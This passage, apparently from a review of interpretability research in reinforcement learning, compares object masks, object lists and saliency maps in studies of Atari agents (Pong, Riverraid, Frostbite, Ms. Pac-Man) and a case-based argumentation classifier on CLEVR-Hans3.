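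The researchers tried four kinds of mask and compared them with the whole image and with a list of object properties. With every kind of input, agents reached the maximum score of 21 on ordinary Pong. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on two altered versions of the game. In one, the enemy stops moving whenever the ball is heading for the agent. In the other, the enemy is hidden:

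| What the agent receives | Enemy stops moving | Enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | −4.4 | – |
| Objects on a black background | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Plain white boxes | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by class | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate layer for each class | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Stopping the enemy is a better test than hiding it. An agent might fail when the enemy disappears simply because it has never seen such an image, but a stationary paddle looks normal. The low scores of the whole-image and list agents are therefore strong evidence that they were following the enemy.

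Most agents with masks did much better, although nobody had told them to ignore the enemy. Blüml and colleagues think this is partly because image-based networks process neighbouring pixels together. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, so these networks can easily learn to connect the two. An agent given a list of numbers can use the enemy's position as easily as the ball's. But the agent with the whole image had the same bias towards neighbouring pixels and still failed, so removing the background must have mattered too. The results also varied a lot, with a reported range of −2 to 20 for white boxes, which suggests that some agents still relied on the enemy.

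So the list, which is the easiest input for a person to read, led to the worst behaviour in the altered games. When a SCoBot learns from such a list, a person can find the fault by reading its tree. An agent that uses masks is less likely to have this fault, but a person would have more trouble finding one because the agent decides inside an image-processing network.

Masks can also hide something the agent depends on. In Riverraid, a plane flies along a river and must avoid the banks. The masks removed the river, yet agents with masks scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly more than the 7,849 of the agent that saw everything. When the researchers changed the river's course, the agents with masks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, while the agent that saw everything still scored 6,689. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's layout by playing. Someone who inspected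 only the masked images would conclude that the river didn't matter to the agent. A relevance weight or an importance map couldn't correct this mistake, because the river isn't in the input.

Even when a mask includes the right object, the agent may depend on an unexpected property of that object. A shorter paper on the same method, *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reports that turning the player's paddle red in Breakout cut the average score of agents that saw the objects' real colours from 218 to 18. Agents that saw white boxes instead scored 214 before the change and 229 after. Both kinds of mask covered the paddle, so a person could discover the dependence on colour only by changing the colour.

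### Which supplied objects an agent relies on

Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed objects one kind at a time. They worked with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, avoids dangerous animals and can eat fish for extra points. A hand-written program used colour and position to produce eight masks, each for a different kind of thing. The researchers trained ten agents for each type of input. The table gives their average scores after the equivalent of one day and seven days of human play:

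| What the agent receives | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 2,443 | 9,748 |
| Image and eight masks | 2,352 | 14,277 |
| Eight masks only | 2,428 | 14,698 |
| Image and one mask for everything that moves | 4,426 | 13,169 |

The masks clearly helped in the long run. It is less certain that separate masks for different kinds of object helped more than a single mask, because the gap between 13,169 and 14,277 is smaller than the standard error of either score. Only the single mask helped on the first day.

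Davidson and Lake then blanked one mask at a time in the trained agents. Scores collapsed without the mask for the player, the land, the ice floes or the igloo, but fell much less without the masks for dangerous animals. The agents that also received the image did almost as badly as those that didn't, even though the image still showed the missing objects. They relied on the masks and had not learned to find the same information in the image. Some of the collapse may have occurred because the input was unfamiliar, since an empty player mask would have been unusual in training.

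Most surprisingly, blanking the mask for fish raised the median score of the agents that had only masks. Davidson and Lake think eating fish distracted those agents from finishing levels, which is worth more over a whole game. An object can therefore earn reward directly and still lower the total. Here, as in Pong, a person could improve on what the agent had learned from reward by removing an object.

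In another test, the researchers surrounded the player with aliens from a different game, Space Invaders. Agents with masks gave the situation a high value when the researchers marked the aliens as fish in the masks, and a low value when they marked them as dangerous animals. The aliens' appearance made almost no difference, even to agents that also received the image, so an inspector who looked only at the screen could not have explained the change in value.

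Correct labels did not ensure that the agents recognised a way out of danger. The researchers stranded the player on one ice floe among crabs, then added floes that led either to land or nowhere. The agents valued the escape route only slightly more than the dead ends, and just one of the differences was statistically significant. The agents could identify each object from the masks, but they still had to work out which floes the player could reach.

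### What people could predict

To find out whether information about objects helps people, someone has to ask them. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did this with an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. A program located each object by sliding small sample pictures across the screen until one matched. The researchers then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and recalculated $Q$, the total future reward the agent expects from its chosen action $a$:

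$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s$ is the original image and $s_o$ is the image without object $o$. The value of $w$ is positive if the object raises the expected reward and negative if it lowers it. An object saliency map shows each object in a shade of grey that depends on $w$. The researchers judged by eye that these maps were clearer than maps of individual pixels.

A large $w$ doesn't always explain the agent's choice. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from going right and 8 from going left, and painting over a ghost raises these to 14 and 12. The ghost's $w$ is −4, so it stands out on the map. But the agent goes right whether or not the ghost is there, because the ghost lowers both values by the same amount. Explaining why the agent chose right over left requires comparing the ghost's effect on both actions.

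Forty people took part in two tasks. In the first, they watched a five-second clip of the agent playing, saw three saliency maps, and decided whether the maps came from that clip. The wrong maps came from clips in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. People were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With practice, they improved from 56.5 per cent in the first ten trials to 65.5 per cent in the last ten.

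The group did better than its members. Iyer and colleagues combined the 40 answers for each trial and calculated a score of 0.81, which means that for a correct pairing and a wrong pairing picked at random, there was about an 81 per cent chance that more people had accepted the correct one. But someone inspecting an agent usually can't combine answers from 40 people.

The second task is closer to what an inspector needs. Each clip stopped just before an important move, and people had to predict which way Pac-Man would go. Half of them saw the last frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw the same frames as saliency maps:

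| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 58.0% |
| Screenshots | 56.5% |

The difference was not significant. With ten predictions per person, it amounts to one extra correct answer for every seven people or so.

Iyer and colleagues take a more positive view. Because the maps didn't identify the objects or show the walls, the researchers think people must have compensated with information that the screenshots lacked. This inference is reasonable, but nobody in the study predicted moves from maps and screenshots together, as an inspector would normally do. The researchers also suspect that people had too little training with the maps.

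In one of the ten clips, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the people with screenshots predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Of those with maps, 60 per cent correctly predicted down. The maps seem to have helped here because a person would go for the cherry and the agent didn't. The maps group did better on one other clip and the screenshot group on a third. The overall variation between clips was significant, but none of the three individual differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten clips.

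In this study, people had chosen the sample pictures that defined each object. Learned slots can split a ghost in two or merge it with a wall, and participants would have to cope with those errors too, so the results can't be assumed to apply to slots.

Such a study might do better to ask people what the agent would do if an object were missing or behaved differently than to ask them to predict its next move. Someone who wrongly believed that the Pong agent was following the ball, rather than the enemy paddle, would still predict most of its moves correctly, because the enemy paddle is almost always at the ball's height. Their predictions would fail only when the enemy stopped moving or disappeared. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change for an agent to act differently, are under-represented in research on reinforcement learning.

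### Putting names on learned slots

*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) combines learned slots with decisions that a person can read. Its system classifies pictures and doesn't act or learn from reward. Slot Attention first divides the picture into objects, without using reference outlines. Small networks then translate each slot into words such as "large", "metal" and "cube". These networks learn from labels for the objects' properties, so people supply the vocabulary.

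The system classifies a picture by comparing it with stored cases that support different answers. For example, a picture may contain a large cube, a large cylinder and another cube. The default answer is class 0. One stored case has a large cylinder and belongs to class 1, so it counts against the default. Another has both a large cylinder and a large cube and belongs to class 0. This second case matches the picture more closely, so it overrides the first and the answer remains class 0. The system ignores cases with a small sphere because the picture has none.

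The researchers tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset with a deliberate trap. One class consists of pictures with a large cube and a large cylinder. In training, the large cubes in this class are always grey, but in the test they can be any colour. A classifier that has learned "large grey cube" should therefore do worse in the test:

| Classifier | Cubes coloured as in training | Cubes of any colour |
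|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 59.0% | 48.7% |
| NS-CL, an earlier system that also uses slots | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| System with arguing cases | 75.6% | 75.1% |

The case-based argumentation system barely lost accuracy, so it seems to have avoided the trap. NS-CL lost much more accuracy but was still more accurate than that system in the test.

A person who follows one of these arguments reads the words, not the slots. If a slot merges two objects, or a small network misclassifies a cylinder as a cube, the argument may be logical but refer to an object that isn't in the picture. The person would have to compare the words with the picture to notice.

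The arguments can also become very long. De Olim Gaul and colleagues illustrate the method with a few cases, but the largest model in their system drew on more than 900. They warn that people can find so many arguments hard to interpret, so they group similar cases to reduce the number. Their evaluation measures how often the classifications are correct, but not how many cases a person could follow.
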